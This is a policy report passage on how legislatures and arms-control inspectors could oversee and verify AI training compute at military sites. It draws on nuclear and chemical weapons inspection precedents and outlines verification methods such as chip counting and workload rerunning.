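Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. GAO has partly replaced them with a science and technology team, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, so it is more useful for judging how well an agency manages an AI system than for measuring how much computing the agency used. GAO could probably hire a few engineers who have run large clusters, but it would have to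 compete with AI companies' salaries and wait for the new staff to get clearances.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The United States already has a civilian body that inspects secret weapons sites. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after accidents and the waning of the Cold War drew attention to the dangers of making nuclear weapons. The board oversees about 100 facilities at ten Department of Energy sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It has five seats and about 110 employees, roughly 65% of them in technical jobs.

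The department and its contractors must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. Congress chose those words after the department tried to narrow the board's access with a 2018 order. The board can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, according to DNFSB's *Board Tools*. Its statute, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires it to review the design of a new facility before construction begins. A similar power over military data centers would let reviewers ask for better logs or meters while they were still cheap to install.

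The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must answer them in writing, but the board can't fine the Department of Energy or close a building. Inspectors who work full time at five of the sites send weekly reports, which the board posts online. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) reports that the department supplies more than 3,000 documents a year. That is about 40 for each technical employee, so secrecy hasn't prevented a steady exchange of information.

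The board's findings can be specific. Its most recent recommendation, from January 2024, concerned the movement of radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had not analyzed some possible accidents, such as a truck going off a cliff. In fiscal 2024 the board also sent 20 letters about safety problems, half of which required a reply from the department. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, says past recommendations saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents. The alliance campaigns about nuclear sites and wants to keep the board, and savings from accidents that didn't happen are hard to estimate.

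However, the board covers only Department of Energy sites and has never overseen the armed services. Sosson lists further exclusions, including the naval reactor program and the transport of nuclear explosives. The board also isn't responsible for the safety of the weapons. At Lawrence Livermore, the board can inspect the building where staff handle plutonium but has no authority over the El Capitan supercomputer, because a computer is not a nuclear facility. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover military computing, and the services would probably ask for exclusions of their own.

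The board also depends on the president and the Senate to fill its seats. It has not had five members since 2017. GAO interviewed two members and found that each had taken more than a year to be confirmed, and that one had joined nearly two years into a five-year term. The board fell below its quorum of three in January 2025. Patricia Lee became the only member when the acting chairman left that October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

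A chair can exercise some of the nuclear board's powers alone, but only for a year. Without new members, the board would have lost the power to issue formal recommendations in January 2026, though its inspectors could have kept inspecting and writing reports. An administration that disliked a similar board for AI could weaken it by nominating nobody. A law could reduce this risk by letting members serve until their successors take office. Congress restricted such extended service on the nuclear board in 2019, partly to remove members who worked badly together.

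### Leases, permits and environmental reviews

People without clearances can learn about a military data center from its contracting documents. The Army's documents for private data centers at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood show the parcels of land it is considering. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the site at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses. The Army also asked bidders how they would assess local opposition.

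These documents exist because the Army needs private bidders. They show where a building may go and sometimes its power supply, but not who will use the chips. The Army has said it wants access to computing power in exchange for the land at Fort Bliss and Dugway, so the most useful figure would be the military's share of the capacity. That figure could be in a lease annex that the Army doesn't publish.

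Air permits are a better guide to size, since they often list every generator. The Clean Air Act also bars companies from withholding emissions data as a trade secret. But the president can exempt any plant, private or federal, from limits on hazardous pollutants for two years at a time if the control technology isn't available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants this way in 2025.

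Environmental reviews can be the most detailed of these records. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, which can include leasing base land to a developer. In 2010, the NSA published a full study of an expansion at its Maryland headquarters, covering new buildings and their emergency generators.

An agency can withhold the classified parts of an environmental review. In 1981 the Supreme Court went further, in a case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. It held that the Navy could not be forced to produce a public study of the risks, because the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store weapons there. An armed service might make the same argument about a data center whose purpose was secret. The argument would be harder to apply to the data center's turbines, because their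 effect on the air doesn't depend on what the chips are used for.

### The xAI turbine case

A dispute in Mississippi is testing how far military need can block these public channels. Elon Musk's xAI runs gas turbines in Southaven, near Memphis, to power data centers for its Grok models. It had 18 turbines there in summer 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Mississippi's environmental agency had decided the turbines didn't need air permits.

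The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed and sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which private citizens can enforce. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), argues that cutting the power would threaten national security because the Pentagon uses Grok in military operations, and that the court has no role in reviewing these reasons. Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* calls this the first time the government has entered a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

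Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on October 19. She let the government join the case but found nothing in the act that allowed it to end the suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice supports the NAACP, but it quotes the order directly. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim asking the court to declare that the department does have this power.

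On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she wrote that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. That undermines the argument that the turbines could run without permits, though she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

The government also disclosed a good deal about military AI when it tried to end the case. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the court that Grok had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days of the war with Iran. He also said that users of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, process nearly two billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day on the top-secret network, according to Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*.

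We can use that figure to estimate roughly how many chips are involved. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10^20 operations to process two billion tokens. An H100 at 10% utilization, a cautious assumption for this kind of work, performs about 8.6 × 10^18 operations a day, so about 46 of them could handle the load. A model ten times larger would need about 460. Other networks would add to this, but the disclosed use would still be a tiny part of the capacity of a data center the size of Southaven.

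Military use today is therefore a weak reason to keep dozens of turbines running. Stanley's other argument, that xAI needs the power to train future versions, is stronger, but it could apply to almost any large AI company that sells to the Pentagon. If a higher court accepted the government's position, the executive branch could stop citizens from enforcing air pollution law against any of these companies' power plants. The public would then lose court filings like those that revealed the number of turbines in this case.

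### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon has begun to publish less about who runs its AI programs. In September Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. By late November the office's redesigned website named only two leaders, Stanley and his deputy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that earlier versions had listed other officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

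Turnover may partly explain the change. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the job and several other senior posts were empty. The change has little effect on the congressional committees, because Congress can still summon Stanley and ask for an organization chart. But journalists and companies can no longer easily find out who is responsible for a program. A list of names would hardly help an enemy measure the Pentagon's computing.

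### Britain's Parliament

The British Parliament has much less control over military spending. The House of Commons approves the defence ministry's budget in very large blocks, with no separate vote on AI computing, and in practice never changes it. The Defence Committee can question ministers but has no general right to see classified documents.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament, does see secret information. It oversees the spy agencies, including GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and the prime minister can remove material from its reports before publication. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has a legal right to the ministry's records but can't always publish what it finds.

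These checks failed in a recent case. In July 2025 the defence secretary revealed that the ministry had used a court order to hide a program that brought Afghans to Britain after a data leak. The program had already cost about £400 million, as much as the ministry's cloud contract with Google. The Intelligence and Security Committee had not known about it. Parliament might also fail to notice a secret computing program of that size.

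Britain does better on technical advice. A 2016 law created a panel of technology experts to advise the judges who oversee government surveillance. The judges' authority covers interception and similar powers rather than computing, but a legislature could give a panel like this to the committee or auditor that oversees military AI.

### The chain of command and its critics

The military has a serious case for doing most of the checking itself. Commanders already have the clearances, know what a system is for and can stop using it at once. Each additional reviewer is another person who might leak secrets. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes that experts from both parties have long argued for the kind of human accountability that NSPM-11 places on commanders.

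He doubts that people will trust the present White House to carry it out, because the arrangement works only if those in charge respect outside checks. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says an agency can hold someone responsible for exceeding a limit, but the memorandum doesn't settle whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress should set that limit.

The chain of command also works better for assigning blame than for reporting facts. If an AI system helps to hit the wrong building, investigators can ask which commander approved the strike. But a secret training run may have no victim and no obvious failure, so nobody outside the chain of command would know to ask about it. The officer who ordered the run would also decide whether to report it. GAO suggests that Congress made the nuclear safety board independent out of a similar concern that the department's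 own overseers might put production ahead of safety.

Nguyen thinks Congress should write the memorandum's accountability rules into law and pay for independent evaluation. Commanders would remain responsible for what they do with AI, and lawmakers would no longer have to rely entirely on the commanders' own reports.

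## What have arms inspectors been allowed to see on military sites?

Foreign inspectors have counted the warheads on Russian and American missiles and watched soldiers destroy poison gas. Armed forces often accepted such visits when they could hide the design of their weapons. They might let inspectors count AI chips on a military base on similar terms. They seem much less likely to let inspectors learn what the chips are computing, because governments have usually withheld that kind of information.

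### Uranium for submarines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't secretly make them. Each country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, which inspectors compare with their own measurements. These checks, known as safeguards, cover material in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids these countries to build nuclear explosives, but it doesn't forbid their navies to run submarines on nuclear fuel. The committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement therefore wrote an exemption, paragraph 14, according to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2023).

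Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, a state that wants to move nuclear material into military use must first tell the agency. It must confirm that this breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make a nuclear explosive from the material while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time, the state reports the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and any exports. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

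The IAEA has to agree to the timing and the reports, but it has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it. No country appears to have completed such an arrangement. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but dropped the idea. Australia and Brazil both plan to have them and have been negotiating with the agency. The amounts of uranium involved are large. An American submarine reactor holds at least a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the agency treats 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb.

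A similar clause for chips would let an army declare that it had, for example, 34,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and say nothing about their use. Other governments would then know roughly how much the army could train in a year, which is much more than any armed force publishes now. With uranium, inspectors could also measure the returned fuel and find out whether any was missing, as it would be if some had gone into a bomb. They could not check chips this way, because a chip comes back the same whatever it has computed.

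The standard agreement also has a rule for small quantities that might suit chips better. A country can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium from safeguards, in total across the country. If a compute agreement exempted every small data center, a government could get a large cluster exempted by splitting it among many of them. A national limit would remove that advantage.

### The nuclear-armed states' exclusions

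The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states and doesn't require any of them to accept safeguards. All five have signed voluntary agreements that let the IAEA inspect some civilian material. States without nuclear weapons have undertaken to accept safeguards on their peaceful activities, according to the preamble of the agreement that the UK government (2018) signed before leaving the EU's nuclear organization. Britain can withdraw material from that agreement for reasons of national security.

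The United States has a similar exclusion in its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The American protocol, which took effect in 2009, uses the standard text but does not apply where it would give the agency access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places or information connected with them. The United States decides which activities qualify. Under a compute agreement with the same exclusion, inspectors could visit commercial data centers but probably not the Pentagon's AI Arsenal or a classified cloud.

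IAEA inspectors have nevertheless worked inside the American nuclear weapons complex. In the 1990s the United States declared some of its weapons material surplus and put about 12 tonnes of it under safeguards, at sites including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Inspectors could measure this material because its shape and composition were not secret. Much of the remaining surplus was still in weapon parts.

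### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way of inspecting parts from nuclear weapons. Inspectors needed to confirm that a closed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning anything about the weapon's design.

Their solution was an information barrier. The instruments and a computer sit in a shielded enclosure, and the inspectors outside see only a red or green light for each question. The questions were whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of weapons grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. To answer the last one, the equipment combines two measurements. Neutrons reveal the mass of one form of plutonium, plutonium-240, and gamma rays reveal what share of the total it makes up:

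Plutonium mass = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ share of plutonium-240

Suppose the neutron detector finds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this is 6% of the plutonium in the container. The container then holds 2.5 kilograms of plutonium. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the light turns green, and nobody sees the 2.5-kilogram figure. The computer keeps no record, and the equipment shuts down if anyone opens it.

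American scientists showed Russian visitors a system of this kind working on a real weapon part at Los Alamos in 2000. Russian scientists later built one at the Sarov weapons laboratory and showed it to Americans in 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended.

Neither side could easily trust the measuring equipment. If the host builds it, the inspectors have to worry about a hidden switch that makes it always show a green light. If the inspectors build it, the host has to worry that it secretly records the measurements. The usual proposal is to make several identical copies from parts that both sides have approved. The inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart. This makes cheating riskier, but an expert could still miss a well-hidden change.

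Politics seems to have been the larger obstacle. The three parties declared their work complete in 2002, with a model agreement largely drafted, but neither the United States nor Russia signed one. Both countries had new presidents who were less interested in the project, and no treaty obliged them to put any weapons material under inspection. Neither side got as far as relying on the technology, which might have needed years more work.

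Simpler measurements have worked on military sites. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the similar SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed missile canister. The Soviet Union accepted this because the measurement identified the missile without revealing much about the warhead.

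An information barrier for a data center could show inspectors only whether any job had used more than 10^26 operations. The measurement is difficult because a computer's log contains whatever its software writes there, whereas plutonium gives off radiation that its owner can't switch off. Engineers would have to find a physical signal from the chips that is as hard to fake as that radiation, or protect the software that keeps the log.

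### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors the broadest legal access to military sites of any major arms treaty. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any facility on the other's territory, declared or undeclared. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and none may be a national of either country. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

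The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the deadlines. These are the ones for an undeclared site, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed perimeter or offers a different one |
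| 36 hours | The team reaches the site |
| 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
| 84 hours after that | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

While the two sides argue about the perimeter, the team can watch the exits and take samples of air and soil in a band up to 50 meters wide outside it. If the two sides can't agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the host's version applies. It must include the whole area the accusing country asked for, so the host can't use this rule to leave out a building.

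Inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect sensitive items but still requires it to answer the inspectors' question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also make the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random or allow only one inspector into a particular room.

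In return, the host has to allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, and may not use national security to conceal a violation. If it keeps something from view, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing has nothing to do with chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report has to assess how well the host cooperated, so a host that covers everything may still arouse suspicion.

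Managed access would need different rules for AI. A host can reasonably cover a computer during a chemical inspection, because the inspectors are looking for something else. Inspectors at a data center would be there to see the computers. The host might still blank the screens and hide project names, but it would have to leave the racks and cables visible so that inspectors could count the chips.

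The deadlines would also be a problem. If the host gets the minimum notice and uses all the time allowed, five days pass before it has to let inspectors in. Traces of nerve agent can stay in soil and pipes much longer, but an operator could save a half-trained model, delete the job and start a harmless one within an hour or so. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in 16-bit numbers, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors may check most vehicles leaving the site, but the annex doesn't let them search people or private cars.

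Removing the chips would be much harder. The 100 racks of Rubins needed for a 100-day run at California's threshold weigh well over 100 tonnes and have cooling pipes attached. Starting 12 hours after the team arrived, the host would also have to record each truck that left. Five days would therefore be plenty of time to hide a site's work, but probably not most of its hardware.

### Why nobody has asked for one

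No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred missions the OPCW arranges case by case, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but its members have neglected some of the preparations. Only 86 of the 193 members had decided which radio frequencies an inspection team could use.

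Requesting an inspection under the convention is risky for the country that does it. That country has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or show how good its satellites are. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. A government might reasonably decide to keep watching the site in secret instead.

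In the 1998 law that puts the convention into effect, the United States also gave its president the power to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. Congress knew when it approved the convention that inspectors might ask to enter a secret American base, and it wanted to be able to keep them out. No president has used this power.

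Routine inspections of declared sites have gone much better. OPCW inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, most of it at military depots in Russia and the United States. The United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky in 2023. The armies involved had already decided to give the weapons up, so they had little left to hide.

### Undeclared military sites

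An undeclared facility is one that a state has not reported, although an agreement requires it to. In Syria, such sites stayed hidden for years even with inspectors in the country. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Bashar al-Assad and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors doubted that its declaration was complete and spent the next decade asking about the gaps.

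The inspectors made much more progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In January 2026 they spent three days at a military base where the new authorities were keeping undeclared items for them (OPCW, 2026). In May a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at other sites (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The inspectors' legal powers were much the same before and after 2024, but the new government wanted them to find the weapons.

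Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea that seemed to contain nuclear waste, after the United States had shown it satellite images. North Korea refused, saying they were ordinary military sites. The IAEA had good evidence of where to look but could not force North Korea to let inspectors in. A month later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

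From 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where it suspected past work on nuclear explosives. Iran did not grant access until September 2015, when its own staff took samples there while the IAEA watched through cameras. The agency's head then entered the building. By that time Iran had renovated it, and satellite images had shown years of construction around it. The IAEA could not determine from the samples what had happened there. A data center operator would need far less time to remove the evidence of a training run.

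Inspectors got much wider rights in Iraq, but only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council let them go anywhere and copy any records, but in September 1991 Iraqi forces held one team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the team had found documents about a secret nuclear weapons program. Inspecting such documents is probably the closest precedent for inspecting the logs of a military computing cluster, though Iraq had accepted the inspections only under the threat of force.

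### Counting warheads under New START

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under New START, a treaty they signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. According to a State Department fact sheet (2010), the two sides told each other the number, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. The two sides updated this data every six months and notified each other of changes in between, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

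Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check these declarations. Ten were for sites with deployed weapons, and eight were for sites with only non-deployed ones, such as stored missiles. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the cones that hold the warheads, but inspectors still had to be able to count them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

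Ten inspections a year could catch cheating among hundreds of missiles, because a cheater could not know which ones the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and the inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year. They would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one violation. If the country cheated on only 5% of its missiles, the chance would be 40% in one year and 79% over three. The real odds were somewhat lower, because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases.

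By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. This is the best evidence that rival armed forces can accept regular counts of their weapons. But the treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so inspectors never counted thousands of them.

### Suspension and expiry

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally barred them in August 2022, citing problems with access for its own inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the Russian leaders' argument that inspectors could gather intelligence to help Ukraine attack the bases they visited. The fear had some basis, because Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian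 bomber base two months before the suspension, but inspections had by then been on hold for almost three years. The operator of a military data center could make the same argument, because a visitor would see where its power and cooling equipment was.

Russia promised to stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer check this properly. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying or give its total number of weapons. In *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, expected satellites to remain good enough for counting missiles, launchers and bombers. It was less confident about counting the warheads on each missile, which satellites can't see. Checks on AI would probably have a similar limit, since satellites can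 measure a large data center but inspectors would have to go inside to count the chips.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has little reason to accept limits yet. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

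The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The three countries currently have no inspections for their nuclear forces, so an AI agreement among them would have to create its own.

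### What hosts accepted and what they kept back

| Agreement | What hosts accepted | What they could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA standard agreement, paragraph 14 | Reports of quantity and composition | The military activity |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Access to suspect sites and tests for banned chemicals | Papers, computers and unrelated equipment |
| New START | Locations, identification numbers and warhead counts | Warhead designs and stored warheads |
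| Trilateral Initiative (never in use) | Yes-or-no answers about plutonium | Shape, exact mass and exact composition |

The middle column makes hosts look more open than they have been. No state appears to have used paragraph 14, and none has used the convention's right to inspect suspect sites. New START inspections did work between rivals for about nine years, and the inspectors mostly counted objects and checked them against a list.

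### How chips differ from missiles

Chips are much more numerous than missiles, but this may be the easiest difference to handle at a known site. If AI Arsenal were split equally among five sites, each would have about 34,000 Rubin chips in 472 racks. A team that spent five minutes on each rack would finish in 39 hours, less than half the time a challenge inspection allows. Opening the racks to confirm that the chips were real would take longer, but the team could open only a random sample.

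The small size of chips matters more at undeclared sites. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a very large truck, but 28 racks in an ordinary-looking building could hold about 2,000 Rubin chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a year. New START's inspectors could rely on satellites to reveal most undeclared launchers, while a compute inspectorate would have to rely much more on records of chip production.

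Chips' civilian uses would give inspectors more to count, but the task would still be possible. Uranium also has civilian uses, so the IAEA counts the material in reactors and fuel plants as well. An AI inspectorate would probably have to count chips in commercial data centers too, since an army could otherwise borrow them from a company. Deciding what the agreement would limit is harder. Governments could cap nuclear missiles without harming the economy because no company needs one, but a cap on chips would also restrict hospitals, banks and software companies.

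The most serious weakness in the analogy is that software can quickly change what a cluster does. A missile is still a missile after inspectors count it, and adding warheads to it takes a crew and special equipment. A cluster can switch from translating documents to training a cyberweapon in minutes, with no visible change. Inspectors can therefore count a site's chips, but they can establish what the chips are doing only at the time of the visit. American officials who visited exported supercomputers in the 1990s had the same problem.

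Permanent monitoring would help, and it has precedents. Under the INF Treaty and later START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States kept inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2009. They checked what left through the gates but did not watch the work inside. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could already count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. An army might accept this on the Votkinsk model, but checking the software would require access to the work inside, which the Votkinsk inspectors did not have.

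Governments might accept more inspection if they were frightened enough. Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared dangers can bring rivals together quickly, and give the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. Washington and Moscow agreed to ban most nuclear tests the next year, but they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted about seven a year and the Soviets offered three. American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988.

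## What could a treaty verify at military computing sites?

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared military site with existing technology, but to check what the chips compute, they would need equipment that engineers have mostly not built or tested. The checks would also have to be very accurate, because a few percent of a large military stock of chips is enough for a training run at California's threshold.

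### How the main proposals treat armed forces

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), used principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

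The draft treaty would give each member 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Members would also have to register the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and give 14 days' notice before moving them. A single rack of 72 Rubin chips has 18 times the computing power of the threshold, so the rule would probably cover the shipping-container computers that the Pentagon wants in the field. The draft makes an exception for emergency moves, but a field headquarters may need to move every few days.

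The draft covers armed forces, but Article VII allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but think inspectors must still verify that no prohibited work is done at these sites. They leave the details to negotiation and admit that other members may see lighter checks as unfair. Where inspectors can't get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, which an army would find hard to accept if it used the same chips to run operations.

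Baker and colleagues describe methods of checking rather than a treaty. They group the methods into six layers:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work by other states

Each verification layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, whether the party under inspection is a company or a government. One possible rule would restrict large models specialized for military purposes. It would not cover small models, which may be enough for many narrow military uses.

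Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will take part in the main AI projects and that a well-funded state may try to cheat. They advise against putting AI data centers on military installations, where inspections would be harder. The US Army and Air Force, however, are offering base land to data center companies.

If the data center is already on a base, a secure processor attached to each AI chip could record what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses using such devices at military sites. The site could stay air-gapped, and only a statement that it had complied would leave the building.

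Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning some of the declared work. Their comparison leaves out national sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other, which are probably harder problems at a military site than the technical ones.

### Which methods exist now

| Method | What it could show | How soon |
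|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips a site has, and that none have left | Now |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Signs of any kind of violation | Now, but with uncertain reliability |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | That a site can't carry out a large training run efficiently | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Whether chips did the declared work | Under two years for one design |
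| Power sensors | Roughly how much the chips computed | After more research on how to interpret the readings |
| Rerunning samples of the work | Whether a declared job happened as described | After more research, and once both sides have a cluster they trust |
| Security features inside new chips | The most complete record of what chips did | Two to five years, plus time to replace old chips |

These are estimates from 2024 and 2025, and AI tools may have sped up some of the work since then. Some AI chips already have security features of this kind, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would stop a government that wanted to cheat. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technology from Intel and its competitor AMD.

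Slow network links may suit armed forces best, because inspectors would not need to see any code, data or models. Training requires chips to exchange huge updates, while a finished model only needs to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but a link of only about one megabit per second to the outside. At that speed, a single exchange of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, about two terabytes, would take about 185 days. It would still take more than 11 days if the operator compressed the updates to one bit per parameter.

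A group of 128 Rubins working alone would also be too slow, needing about 15 years at 40% utilization to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to detect any changes to the cabling. However, staff could quickly replace the slow links if their government decided to leave the treaty, and new training methods might need less communication between groups.

### How inspectors would check a workload

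Suppose an army says that it used 720 Rubin chips for 100 days to train a translation model with 10^25 operations. Inspectors could check this claim without taking the model away:

1. The army records the run. It saves the training code, the data, the order in which the model processed the data and, say, 1,000 copies of the model at regular intervals.
2. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every file. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the file.
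3. The inspectors then choose some intervals at random. For each one, a computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier copy of the model, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy.
4. Further tests look for signs that the army forged the record.
5. The inspectors add up all the work the army has declared and compare it with the work its chips could have done, using power readings and the number of hours the chips ran.

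If the army had forged 5% of the intervals, a random check of 60 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one forged interval. Repeating 60 intervals out of 1,000 takes 6% of the original computing. A single rack of Rubin chips could do that in 60 days.

The repeated training will not match the original exactly, because results vary slightly between chips and even between runs on the same chip. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences without making forgery too easy. Baker and colleagues report that these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating in some training experiments.

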